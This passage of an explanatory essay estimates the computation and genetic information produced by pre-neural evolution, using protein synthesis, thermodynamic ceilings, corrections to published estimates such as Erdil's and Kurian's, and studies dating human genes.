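The true number is probably a few times higher, because primary production leaves out two kinds of protein synthesis. Animals and microbes that eat this material build their own proteins from it, and cells constantly reuse amino acids to replace worn-out proteins.

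Individual cells in the ocean make protein very slowly. A typical ocean bacterium contains about 11 femtograms of carbon (a femtogram is 10^-15 grams), so its proteins contain roughly 55 million amino acids. To replace them 8.5 times a year, it would have to join only about 15 amino acids a second. A single ribosome can do that, and a fast-growing *E. coli* cell has tens of thousands.

This suggests that the estimate of 5 × 10^33 copied letters a second is also much too high. Fast-growing *E. coli* copies letters into RNA and joins amino acids at broadly similar rates. If these two rates are also within a factor of ten of each other in nature, the world's cells copy at most about 10^32 letters a second, ten million times less than Landenmark and colleagues' figure.

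Crockford's team estimates that organisms have taken up 10^20 tonnes of carbon over the history of life. If 40 percent of it was available for growth and half of that went into protein, cells have joined about 2 × 10^47 amino acids. Land plants produced much of this material and contain little protein, so 10^47 is a better round number. Multiplying the number of cells that ever lived by 55 million amino acids each gives between 5 × 10^46 and 5 × 10^47. The two results agree, but they aren't independent, because both depend on the same record of primary production.

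Cells also copy their DNA when they divide. An average bacterial or archaeal genome has about 3.2 million letters, so producing 10^39 to 10^40 cells means copying between 3 × 10^45 and 3 × 10^46 letters.

| What to count | Total since life began |
|---|---|
| Cells | 10^39 to 10^40 |
| Letters of DNA copied when cells divide | 3 × 10^45 to 3 × 10^46 |
| Amino acids joined | About 10^47 |
| Letters copied into RNA, if all active cells grew quickly | About 1.5 × 10^50 |
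| Signalling operations in bacteria and archaea | 4 × 10^45 to 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Computation by nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 FLOP |

### Why a copied letter isn't a FLOP

These totals can't be compared directly, because copying a letter of DNA and multiplying two numbers are different kinds of operation, with no fixed way to convert one into the other. Landenmark and colleagues nevertheless make a similar comparison. They measure the biosphere's processing power in "Nucleotide Operations Per Second", by analogy with FLOP/s, and conclude that it is about 10^22 times that of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer.

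A floating-point operation takes two multi-digit numbers and produces a new number that depends on both. A polymerase reads one of four possible letters and adds the matching one. The result contains at most two bits of information, which were already in the DNA. The closest equivalent in a computer is copying a file, which takes time and energy but no floating-point operations.

Joining amino acids is similar. For each one, the ribosome in effect looks up an entry in the genetic code, a table with 64 rows. When a cell makes a thousand copies of the same protein, it looks up the same entries a thousand times. A program that models the cell could instead store the number of copies and add a thousand to it in a single operation.

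But simulating the atoms of a ribosome as it adds one amino acid would take an enormous number of operations. So a copied letter or an added amino acid could count as anything from zero to many trillions of FLOP, depending on the level of detail. The same problem arises on a larger scale with cell divisions, since simulating one could mean adding one to a counter or simulating the whole life of a cell.

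The part of gene expression that matters most for computation is the control of which genes are copied and how often. In the lac operon, for example, a single switch determines whether the cell produces the proteins for digesting lactose, and the cell may then copy thousands of letters to make them. That copying is mostly manufacturing. The signalling estimate already allows for this kind of control, because it includes the computation needed to update a gene network.

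If the unit is letters or amino acids, the same unit should apply to neurons. Cotra's 10^21 nematodes have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, fewer than one in a million of the world's cells. Neurons are larger and more active than most bacteria, but even if each one made proteins a thousand times as fast as an average cell, they would make less than a thousandth of all protein. Nervous systems are a negligible part of life's activity by this measure, mainly because the unit measures growth and maintenance, while brains are unusual for how much they compute.

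## Upper limits from energy and physics

The totals for cells depend on guesses about what each cell did, but physics offers a check that doesn't rely on those guesses. Some steps in a computation require a minimum amount of energy, and scientists know fairly accurately how much sunlight reaches the Earth. Dividing the energy in that sunlight by this minimum gives the largest number of these steps that could have happened.

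Published ceilings on evolution's computation range from 2 × 10^40 to 10^70 operations. Part of this range comes from arithmetic mistakes. The rest arises because some ceilings are limits on what living things could have computed, while others are estimates of the compute needed to simulate their atoms. With the mistakes corrected, every ceiling is well above Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for nervous systems, so physical limits don't rule out a large amount of computation by other cells.

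### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit is the least energy that erasing one bit of information can cost at a given temperature. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed it in 1961:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

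Erasing a bit requires energy. Erasing means setting the bit to 0 whatever it was before, so a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 goes from two possible states to one, which reduces its disorder. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered, which they do by absorbing heat.

The modern version of the rule also covers other computations. The minimum energy is kT multiplied by the fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the state is. If a bit already has a 90 percent chance of being 0, erasing it removes less uncertainty, so the minimum energy is 47 percent of that for a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

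The limit rises by only 29 percent between 0 and 80 °C, according to *Proteinoid Computing on Olivine Substrates*, so a ceiling on early life's computation hardly depends on how warm the oceans were.

The Landauer limit is harder to apply to living things. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, discusses a calculation for the human brain, which uses about 20 watts, enough to erase roughly 10^22 bits a second at the limit. He accepts this as a rough ceiling but expects it to be far too high, because a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit. He thinks a rigorous version would take a large research project, partly because a brain constantly receives new inputs and performs many computations at once.

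Wolpert points out that reversible computing doesn't get around the limit if the machine is to be used again. A reversible computer avoids erasing anything as it runs by keeping enough information to undo every step. But anyone who wants to reuse the machine has to clear that information, which cancels the energy saving.

### Erdil's ceiling from sunlight

The AI researcher Ege Erdil used the Landauer limit to set an upper bound on evolution's computation, treating the whole Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, describes his calculation step by step.

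The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Erdil first assumed a temperature of 3 K, close to that of deep space, where erasing a bit costs only about 3 × 10^-23 joules. That would allow about 10^47 erasures a year. He then applied four discounts:

| Reason for the discount | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K | 2 |
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
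| Real systems use more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
| Evolution uses only a small part of the energy | 2 to 3 |
| Total | 10 to 13 |

Erdil applied a discount of 11 orders of magnitude, leaving 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The full range of his discounts gives 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP. In a LessWrong post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he calls 10^45 "sufficiently big to be safe".

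The discount for temperature follows directly from the formula. The discount for evolution's share of the energy can be checked against photosynthesis, which takes up 280 billion tonnes of carbon each year. At roughly 40,000 joules per gram of carbon, this stores 1.1 × 10^22 joules, or 0.3 percent of the Earth's energy budget. That is a discount of about 2.6 orders of magnitude, well within Erdil's range.

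The discount for inefficiency is much less certain. A factor of 10,000 to 100,000 may be right for brains, but some of the machinery inside cells wastes far less energy. Erdil's upper limit also covers only a billion years. Extending it to the 3.8 billion years since life began would roughly quadruple it.

### A ceiling based on the brain's efficiency

Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's upper limit during a 2023 mentoring programme. They reasoned that a human performs more computation per joule than sunlight produces on average, since much sunlight only warms air, water and rock. Multiplying the total energy of the sunlight by the human rate should therefore overestimate the computation and give an upper limit.

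They calculated one ceiling of 6.07 × 10^40 FLOP from the energy that a brain consumes, and another of 1.67 × 10^40 FLOP from all the food that a person eats. Both are below Cotra's 10^41, so if these ceilings are right, even her total for nervous systems is too high. Ahuja and Schmidt published their summary as a draft and warned that they might not have fully checked its facts.

Their method doesn't lead to these numbers. At Cotra's rate for the brain, it gives:

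4 × 10^24 joules a year × 10^9 years = 4 × 10^33 joules

10^15 FLOP/s / 20 watts = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

4 × 10^33 × 5 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

This is about three million times their ceiling. A person who eats 1,500 kilocalories a day uses about 73 watts, which gives 5.5 × 10^46 FLOP, also about three million times the ceiling.

No discount explains the gap. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, describes the method as simply dividing the available energy by the energy cost of one FLOP. The likeliest explanation is that they left out the billion years. Their result for the brain matches this calculation:

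1.734 × 10^24 joules × 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s / 20 watts = 6.07 × 10^40 FLOP

Sunlight strikes the Earth at about 1.73 × 10^17 watts, so 1.734 × 10^24 joules would arrive in 10^7 seconds, or about four months. The 10^7 seconds could be a year rounded down to the nearest power of ten. Dividing the same energy by 73 watts gives their other ceiling. Dividing it by the Landauer limit at 3 K gives a result within 3 percent of 6.19 × 10^46, their version of Erdil's starting figure.

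This reconstruction is an inference from the results, but one amount of energy fits all three results, which would be a strange coincidence if the reconstruction were wrong. The missing years would lower the ceilings by a factor of a billion. A rate for the brain 700 times higher than Cotra's would then hide part of the error.

The corrected ceiling of 2 × 10^47 FLOP agrees well with Erdil's. At Cotra's rate, a brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, about seven million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Erdil's combined discount for erasures per FLOP and for inefficiency is similar, a factor of between one million and 100 million. The main remaining difference is that Ahuja and Schmidt count all the sunlight. Counting only the 0.3 percent that photosynthesis captures lowers their ceiling to about 6 × 10^44 FLOP.

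### Why a brain's efficiency can't limit a cell's

An upper limit based on the brain's efficiency is valid only if nothing else in nature computes more efficiently. Measurements suggest that protein synthesis does, at least if adding an amino acid to a protein counts as an operation.

In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (2017), Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues compared the energy a ribosome uses with the minimum physically possible for building the same protein. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so picking the right one from an even mixture reduces entropy by ln 20. The minimum energy per amino acid is kT × ln 20, or 1.24 × 10^-20 joules. A ribosome uses the energy of about four molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, for each amino acid. This is 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, or 26 times the minimum.

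| Process | Energy used, in joules | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Joining one amino acid | 3.2 × 10^-19 | 26 |
| Copying one letter of DNA | 9.5 × 10^-19 | 165 |
| Signalling at a synapse | Varies | 10^5 to 10^8 |
| One bit operation on a supercomputer of the time | 5.3 × 10^-13 | About 2 × 10^8 |

The figure of 26 depends on where the computation begins and ends. Two of the four ATP molecules are used to attach the amino acid to a carrier before it reaches the ribosome, so leaving them out would halve the figure. Including the energy used to copy the gene into RNA would roughly double it. Kempes and colleagues argue that there is no correct choice, because each is suited to a different question. With any of these choices, the ribosome is still thousands of times closer to its minimum than a synapse is.

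Other molecular machinery is efficient too. *Impedance Matching and the Choice Between Alternative Pathways for the Origin* puts the energy use of molecular systems in biology at 20 to 10,000 times the ideal minimum. *Dissipation during the Gating Cycle of the Bacterial Mechanosensitive Ion Channel* reports that a pressure valve in *E. coli* opens and closes near the Landauer limit. By contrast, a single nerve impulse takes about a billion ATP molecules. Splitting one ATP molecule releases enough energy to erase about 30 bits, according to *Omnipresent Maxwell's demons orchestrate information management in living cells*, so an impulse uses enough energy to erase about 30 billion bits.

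The distance signals travel may explain much of the difference. A commenter on Erdil's post argues that brains and computer chips are closer to their practical limits than these comparisons suggest, because both use most of their energy to send signals along wires or fibres. Reliable switching also takes about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, roughly 56 times the Landauer limit. A ribosome doesn't need energy for wiring because it works on molecules that touch it. If the commenter is right, Erdil's large discount for inefficiency applies to systems with long connections, but not to life in general.

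Ribosomes can join about 3 × 10^18 amino acids per joule, while a brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Ahuja and Schmidt's assumption is doubtful even when averaged over all sunlight, most of which never reaches a living thing. Kempes and colleagues calculate an extreme lower bound of 1.86 × 10^30 amino acids a second for the whole biosphere, and the estimate from primary production was about 10^31. Dividing both by the Earth's energy budget gives between 1.5 × 10^13 and 8 × 10^13 amino acids per joule, a range that includes the brain's rate.

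This means that the corrected 2 × 10^47 is an upper limit only for computation that is no more efficient than a brain's. It doesn't prove that cells outcompute brains, because joining an amino acid isn't a FLOP.

### A ceiling for living things alone

The energy that life captures gives a better upper limit than total sunlight, because most sunlight never powers a living thing. *Life's Energy and Information* (Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li, 2020) reports an estimate by the biophysicist Victor Gorshkov that all living things together could process at most about 10^35 bits a second. He assumed that all the energy from photosynthesis goes into computing, at close to the Landauer limit. Repeating the calculation with 1.1 × 10^22 joules a year from photosynthesis gives 1.2 × 10^35 bits a second.

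The same method works for the whole history of life, using Crockford's team's total of 10^20 tonnes of carbon:

10^26 grams × 40,000 joules per gram = 4 × 10^30 joules

4 × 10^30 joules / 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit ≈ 1.4 × 10^51 bits erased

At Erdil's figure of 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, this would be about 10^48 to 10^49 FLOP. To reach that total, organisms would have had to compute with perfect efficiency and spend no energy on growth, movement or repair.

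The signalling totals for bacteria and archaea, from 4 × 10^45 to 4 × 10^47 FLOP, are below this ceiling, but the higher total is uncomfortably close to it. Even at perfect efficiency, the higher total would require 3 to 30 percent of all the energy life has ever captured. The lower total would require 0.03 to 0.3 percent at perfect efficiency, or roughly 1 to 8 percent if signalling were as efficient as a ribosome.

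The same problem applies to a single bacterium. The 2 × 10^-15 watts that keep a laboratory cell alive could erase about 700,000 bits a second, which is enough for 700 to 7,000 FLOP/s. Signalling at 10^3 FLOP/s could therefore use all of that power, though a growing cell has more power available.

This is compatible with the signalling model, which counts the arithmetic a computer would do. When CheY drifts to a motor, the cell doesn't need the many bit erasures that a computer needs to multiply two numbers. But this difference is a reason to treat 10^3 FLOP/s as a measure of the effort needed to model a cell, and the stricter 10 FLOP/s as closer to the work the cell performs.

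Makarieva and colleagues warn that all such ceilings depend on how a bit is defined. Gorshkov, for example, counted one each time a biological molecule dropped from a higher energy state to its lowest one during photosynthesis. Energy use also doesn't measure usefulness. A ribosome uses as much energy to make a virus's protein as to make one the cell needs, just as a book costs the same to print whatever its content.

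### Kurian's estimate from light in protein fibres

Philip Kurian, who works on quantum biology at Howard University, gives a far higher upper limit in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025). He argues that estimates limited to neurons overlook nearly all of life's capacity to compute, and concludes that eukaryotes could have performed up to 10^60 elementary operations during Earth's history.

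His argument relies on a limit to speed instead of a minimum energy cost. The Margolus-Levitin theorem gives the shortest time in which a physical system can change into a completely distinguishable state:

shortest time = π × ħ / (2 × E)

In this formula, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest state. More energy allows faster changes. One particle (photon) of the ultraviolet light that Kurian considers has about 7 × 10^-19 joules, enough for a few times 10^15 changes a second.

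Kurian proposes that this happens in the protein fibres of the cell's internal skeleton, which contain many molecules of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. When many of these molecules share one photon, they can give off light much faster than a single molecule could, an effect called superradiance. Kurian's group measured what fraction of the absorbed light the fibres re-emitted, and found signs of superradiance at room temperature. From calculations and other measurements, they estimated a maximum rate of about 10^13 operations a second for each bundle of fibres.

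The total for all eukaryotes uses these inputs:

- Eukaryotes contain 465 billion tonnes of carbon. At one nanogram (a billionth of a gram) per cell, that makes 4.65 × 10^26 cells.
- Each cell has 100 superradiant fibres.
- Each fibre performs 10^13 operations a second.
- The amount of eukaryotic life has stayed the same for the Earth's whole history, about 1.4 × 10^17 seconds.

Multiplying Kurian's inputs gives about 7 × 10^58 operations, roughly a fifteenth of the published 10^60. The difference matters for his main conjecture, that life's total is about the square root of the 10^120 operations the observable universe could have performed. He equates life's total with the age of the universe divided by the Planck time, an extremely short unit of time in physics. That ratio is about 8 × 10^60, more than a hundred times the product of his inputs.

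The inputs are also uncertain. Plants contain about 450 of the 465 billion tonnes, and they have covered the land for only about 400 million years. Counting eukaryotic life for that long instead of 4.5 billion years reduces the total to about 6 × 10^57. But using Landenmark and colleagues' count of plant cells, which is about fifty times Kurian's count of all eukaryotic cells, would raise the total again.

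A more basic problem is that Kurian calculates how much computation the fibres could do, not how much they did. A fibre can perform these operations only when it has absorbed a photon, and superradiance makes it lose the photon quickly. Kurian suggests that the photons come from the faint light that cells produce through their metabolism, which he calls ultraweak. His total assumes that every fibre runs at full speed all the time, but an estimate of the computation used would need to include how often photons reach the fibres.

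The Earth couldn't supply enough energy for the fibres to run at full speed, which would mean about 5 × 10^41 operations a second. If each operation used up one photon, the fibres would need over two million times the power that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If each operation erased a single bit at the Landauer limit, they would still need about ten thousand times the power that the Earth absorbs.

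Kurian would reply that an operation needn't erase a whole bit, because quantum systems can change state without losing information. But he calculates that a human brain running at the maximum rate would give off up to 10^5 watts while correcting its errors, while a real brain uses about 20 watts.

Kurian also addresses a common objection to quantum effects in biology, that the constant jostling of molecules in a warm cell should destroy these effects almost at once. He answers that an ultraviolet photon has more than a hundred times the typical energy of that jostling, and that his group detected superradiance at room temperature. This is a reasonable defence of the physics, but the experiment is only evidence about how the fibres absorb and emit light. It doesn't show that cells use the fibres to sense something, remember it or choose a response. Until someone finds such a use, Kurian's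 total doesn't belong in an estimate of the work that life performed.

His figure for neurons is more useful. He uses the mass of animal brains to estimate that all animals together perform about 10^25 operations a second, the same rate Cotra gets from the number of worms. The agreement is partly luck, because his inputs imply about a fifteenth as many neurons as Cotra's worms have, each performing 30 times as many operations a second.

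### Simulating every atom

The blogger Meandering Moose estimated the cost of simulating evolution atom by atom, in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, after arguing that neurons have no special place in the process. The estimate starts with 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is:

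10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 operations

The post gives the total as 10^70. It also gives the number of atoms as 10^40, although the three factors multiply to 10^44. Ahuja and Schmidt likewise corrected the total to 10^60.

The estimate assumes 10^44 atoms, a few hundred times the number in living things. The biosphere's roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, together with the water and other elements in living bodies, come to about 4 × 10^41 atoms. But the estimate doesn't allow for all the atoms in their surroundings, since the ocean alone has about 10^47, and 10^44 is less than a thousandth of that.

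Meandering Moose acknowledges that one operation per atom per second is far too low. The rate used for a minimal bacterium, 5 × 10^17 operations per atom per second, would raise the total from 10^60 to 5 × 10^77 operations. 10^60 is therefore not an upper limit on the compute a detailed simulation would need.

It isn't an upper limit on the work living things did either. The energy in all the sunlight Earth absorbs in a billion years is enough to erase about 1.4 × 10^54 bits at 300 K, roughly a millionth of Meandering Moose's total. That total can be larger because atoms can move without erasing a bit at each step. Wolpert likewise notes that brains carry out some operations directly through their chemistry that would be hard to simulate in silicon.

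A replay of evolution might need much less detail. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that, over a billion years, hardware running the video game Minecraft would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a supercomputer simulating the atmosphere about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to Cotra's total, although neither program includes anything that evolves. Ahuja and Schmidt also spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligent life, but made little progress.

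The table below lists the ceilings. The recalculated figures use the same methods as the published ones, with the arithmetic corrected.

| Ceiling | What it limits | Published figure | Recalculated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight at the Landauer limit, 300 K | Bits erased on Earth in a billion years | None | 1.4 × 10^54 bits |
| Sunlight with Erdil's discounts | Evolution's computation in a billion years | 10^45 FLOP | 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP |
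| Sunlight at the brain's efficiency, from Ahuja and Schmidt | Computation no more efficient than a brain's, in a billion years | 6 × 10^40 FLOP | 2 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Sunlight at the human body's efficiency, from Ahuja and Schmidt | Computation no more efficient than a human body's, in a billion years | 2 × 10^40 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^46 FLOP |
| Photosynthesis today at the Landauer limit, from Gorshkov | Bits that living things process each second | 10^35 bits | 1.2 × 10^35 bits |
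| All the energy life has captured, at the Landauer limit | Computation by living things since life began | None | 1.4 × 10^51 bits, or about 10^48 to 10^49 FLOP |
| Light in protein fibres, from Kurian | Capacity of eukaryotes over the Earth's history | 10^60 operations | 7 × 10^58 operations |
| Atom-by-atom simulation, from Meandering Moose | Cost of a replay at one operation per atom per second | 10^70 operations | 10^60 operations |

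## How much information natural selection stored before neurons

The totals for cells and sunlight measure what early evolution used. It is easier to put a limit on what it produced, because organisms pass on the results of natural selection mainly through their DNA. An average bacterial or archaeal genome has 3.2 million letters. At two bits per letter, it can hold at most 6.4 million bits, or 0.8 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo.

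Natural selection had enough time before the first neurons to supply that much information hundreds of times over. But repeating pre-neural evolution could still take a lot of compute, because finding a small amount of information can require an enormous search.

### Why halving a population adds about one bit

Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, so an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 1 in 2^10, represents ten bits.

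If every bacterium in a population divides once per generation and the less fit half of the offspring then die, the population stays the same size and the fittest type can at most double its share. A type that starts as one cell in 1,024 can make up at most one in 512 after one generation, one in 256 after two, and the whole population after ten. Selection would then have made a 1-in-1,024 outcome certain, which is a gain of ten bits in ten generations, or one bit per generation.

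More deaths allow a larger gain. If two parents have 16 offspring and two survive, selection keeps one in eight, a gain of at most log2(8) = 3 bits. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* points out that this limit applies to the whole species, not to each couple. A species with a million couples still gains at most three bits per generation, because all the couples contribute to the same gene pool.

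Without sex, the limit applies to the whole genome, because a cell passes on all its genes together. If two cells have different useful mutations, their descendants compete, and the losing mutation disappears unless it occurs again among the winners.

Kimura himself estimated that a population gains less than one bit of information per generation. He found that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness the population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. His standard value for this loss was 0.199, which gives 0.199 / ln 2 = 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that, at this rate, the ancestors of higher animals had gained about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

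### How recombination can raise the rate

Sexual reproduction can combine useful mutations from different ancestors in one descendant. In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay argued that this can raise the information a species gains through natural selection from about one bit per generation to around the square root of the genome's size in bits.

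His model has a genome with G positions, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. Suppose G is one million and half the positions are good on average. Sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes, so the number of good positions varies among offspring, with a standard deviation of √G / 2, or 500. The fitter half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so removing the other half raises the average by about 400 good positions. The survivors then mix their genes again, which restores most of the variation for the next round.

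At this pace, the population gets all million positions right in roughly 2,500 generations, an average of 400 bits per generation. With mutation alone, this would take about a million generations.

The model relies on several assumptions:

- Each position affects fitness independently of the others.
- Genes mix freely across the whole genome in every generation.
- The population is large enough that it doesn't lose good versions by chance.
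- Selection always removes exactly the less fit half, and what counts as fit never changes.

The first assumption is the least realistic. The effect of one mutation often depends on which others are present. Biologists call this epistasis, and it is ubiquitous in living organisms according to *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025). The second assumption fails for bacteria and archaea, which pick up pieces of one another's DNA but don't shuffle whole genomes each time they reproduce. MacKay's faster rate could therefore apply only to eukaryotes, whose last common ancestor probably reproduced sexually. For the first half of the history of life, one bit per generation is a better estimate.

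### The cost of gaining and keeping information

Neither rate is a strict maximum. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolution's possible outcomes away from what they would be without it. They also measure the cost of selection in bits, so that removing half of a population costs one bit. For a population of N organisms without sex, the limit is:

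information gained per generation ≤ N × cost of selection

The limit can be twice as high for sexual populations. Older work by Kimura and others put the maximum gain at the cost of selection itself, which is N times lower.

The difference comes from chance. In a population of 100, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 percent chance of eventually spreading to every member. To guarantee that it spreads, selection has to restrict reproduction to its carriers. This takes 6.6 bits of selection and gains log2(100) = 6.6 bits of information. But if selection only slightly improves the mutation's chances, its spread is mostly due to random drift, and the population can gain up to 100 bits of information for each bit of selection. Each such mutation contributes only a tiny fraction of a bit, so a population needs many of them to gain much information.

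Hledík and colleagues calculate that weak selection could in theory add 600 bits per generation in humans, enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, partly because some selection was strong and partly because changing conditions can reverse earlier gains.

Selection also has to preserve the information genomes have already gained, because mutations gradually destroy it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* summarises this requirement as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that immediately kills its carrier causes one death. A mutation with a 0.01 percent chance of killing each carrier may spread to 10,000 carriers, but it also causes about one death before it disappears. Protecting a minor gene therefore takes as much selection as protecting a vital one.

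For modern bacteria, this cost is small. When selection removes every harmful mutation, Hledík and colleagues find that each bit of cost maintains about ln 2 / μ bits of information, where μ is the chance of a copying error per letter. Bacteria make very roughly one error per billion letters, so keeping all 6.4 million bits intact would cost:

6.4 × 10^6 × 10^-9 / 0.693 ≈ 0.009 bits per generation

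That is less than 1 percent of the selection available if half of each generation dies.

The first organisms probably copied their genes much less accurately, and their errors could have severely limited how much information they kept. Without recombination, a population of N organisms with an error rate of μ per letter can maintain only about ln(N) / μ bits, however strong selection is. With a billion organisms and one error per hundred letters, the maximum is about 2,000 bits, or 1,000 letters. The last common ancestor of all life had a genome of at least 2.5 million letters. If every letter held the full two bits, that organism's ancestors must already have reduced their errors to fewer than about one in 240,000 letters.

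### Was selection too slow, or genomes too small?

About 3.2 billion years passed between the start of life and the first neurons. The number of generations in that time depends on how quickly cells reproduced. Comparing the number of cells alive at one time with the number that have ever lived gives an average cell life of six weeks to fifteen months, so one generation a year is a fairly cautious choice. The table assumes one bit per generation.

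| Time per generation | Generations before neurons | Bits supplied, compared with the 6.4 million a genome can hold |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.2 × 10^12 | 180,000 times |
| Six weeks, as in ocean water | 2.8 × 10^10 | 4,300 times |
| One year | 3.2 × 10^9 | 500 times |
| One century, as in deep marine sediment | 3.2 × 10^7 | 5 times |

At one bit per generation and one generation a year, selection could have filled a bacterial genome in 6.4 million years. Over 3.2 billion years, even at Kimura's lower rate, it would have supplied about 145 times what the genome can hold. Selection could also have supplied more information than larger genomes can hold. A placozoan genome, with up to 105 million letters, can hold 210 million bits, and at one bit a year selection would have supplied about 15 times that amount over the same period.

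The rate of selection was therefore not the main limit over the period as a whole. Hledík and colleagues similarly conclude that, in typical populations, genome size or some other factor probably limits how much information can be maintained more than selection does.

Limited storage alone doesn't explain the slow pace either, because genomes can grow, and eukaryotic genomes did. The pace may also have been slow because populations ran out of improvements they could reach. Peck and Waxman illustrate this with the NK model, in which a population starts with a random genome and adopts beneficial mutations one at a time until no single change would help.

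If the letters don't interact, about 75 percent of them have to change, and the population always reaches the best possible genome. If every letter interacts with every other, the population gets stuck at a genome that is better than its immediate neighbours but may be far from the best. A population with a genome of L letters gets stuck after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, which is only 17 for 5 million letters.

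This also affects a common method of measuring stored information, which counts the letters where a mutation would do harm and assigns two bits to each. In both versions of the model, any mutation does harm by the end, so the method gives 10 million bits. But in the version with maximum interaction, all but about one letter in 300,000 are still random. Real genomes are somewhere between the two extremes, so 6.4 million bits is an upper limit for a typical bacterium, and the true figure could be much lower.

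### How many human genes are older than animals

Another way to measure what early evolution contributed is by how much of it humans still have. Biologists date a gene by searching for related genes in more and more distant species. The results of this method, called phylostratigraphy, depend heavily on which genes count as related.

De Paiva Lopes, Campos-Laborie and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary hallmarks of the human proteome*, dated 17,437 human genes by looking for orthologs, which are genes in different species that descend from a single gene in the species' common ancestor. Under this strict definition, 6.8 percent of the genes dated from before eukaryotes and 27 percent had appeared by the time of the first animals. Two earlier studies that accepted any sufficiently similar sequence dated 33 and 36 percent of genes to before eukaryotes. *Phylostratigraphic analysis of gene co-expression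 network reveals the evolution of functional modules* traced 68 percent of 17,812 genes to the earliest cellular life or before.

Individual genes are hard to date too. Stein and Hoshen (2021), in *During evolution from the earliest tetrapoda, newly-recruited genes are increasingly paralogues*, compared 13 databases of orthologs and found reasonably consistent age estimates for about 62 percent of 19,781 genes.

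A gene can seem younger or older than it is. A gene that changes quickly may no longer resemble its distant relatives, so it looks too young. In simulations for *Systematic errors in orthology inference and their effects on evolutionary analyses*, nearly all slowly changing genes were dated correctly, but faster ones seemed more recent than they were. By one estimate, this problem explains 20 to 45 percent of the genes that seem to be unique to particular groups of fungi, insects or vertebrates. *Many, but not all, lineage-specific genes can be explained by homology detection* argues that the share is somewhat higher. A gene can instead look too old if researchers mistake a duplicate for an ortholog, as *Functional and evolutionary characteristics of human genes encoding cell surface receptors* explains.

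The best evidence on the age of genes that neurons use comes from *Ionotropic Receptors as a Driving Force behind Human Synapse Establishment* (2020). Viscardi, Imparato and colleagues searched 476 eukaryotes for relatives of 321 human genes involved in five major transmitter systems, including glutamate and dopamine. About 96 percent of the genes belong to families at least as old as the common ancestor of humans and jellyfish. That ancestor was already an animal and probably had neurons, so the share that predates animals is smaller.

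Most receptors that work through second messengers belong to families older than animals. Most ionotropic receptors, which are themselves ion channels and allow fast signalling, belong to families that appeared around the time of the common ancestor of humans and jellyfish. Exceptions include the ionotropic glutamate receptors, which have relatives in plants. Yet *A Post-Synaptic Scaffold at the Origin of the Animal Kingdom* found no ionotropic glutamate receptors in a sponge that has nearly all the other proteins of the receiving side of a synapse. If the plant genes are true relatives, the sponge's ancestors must have lost theirs.

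The figures of 27 and 96 percent measure different things. Viscardi and colleagues date each gene by the origin of its whole family, so every later duplicate counts as old. Their 321 genes form only 88 families. De Paiva Lopes and colleagues use narrower groups, so many of the same duplicates count as new. They place the origin of 29 percent of human genes in early vertebrate history, including many genes for voltage-gated channels, although that protein family is much older.

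Even a single gene can have parts of different ages. *Exploring the early origins of the synapse by comparative genomics* notes that the choanoflagellate *Monosiga brevicollis* has very few of the complete genes for the receiving side of a synapse, but has many of their domains (the working sections of a protein) in other combinations. Much of the novelty in early animals came from rearranging these domains.

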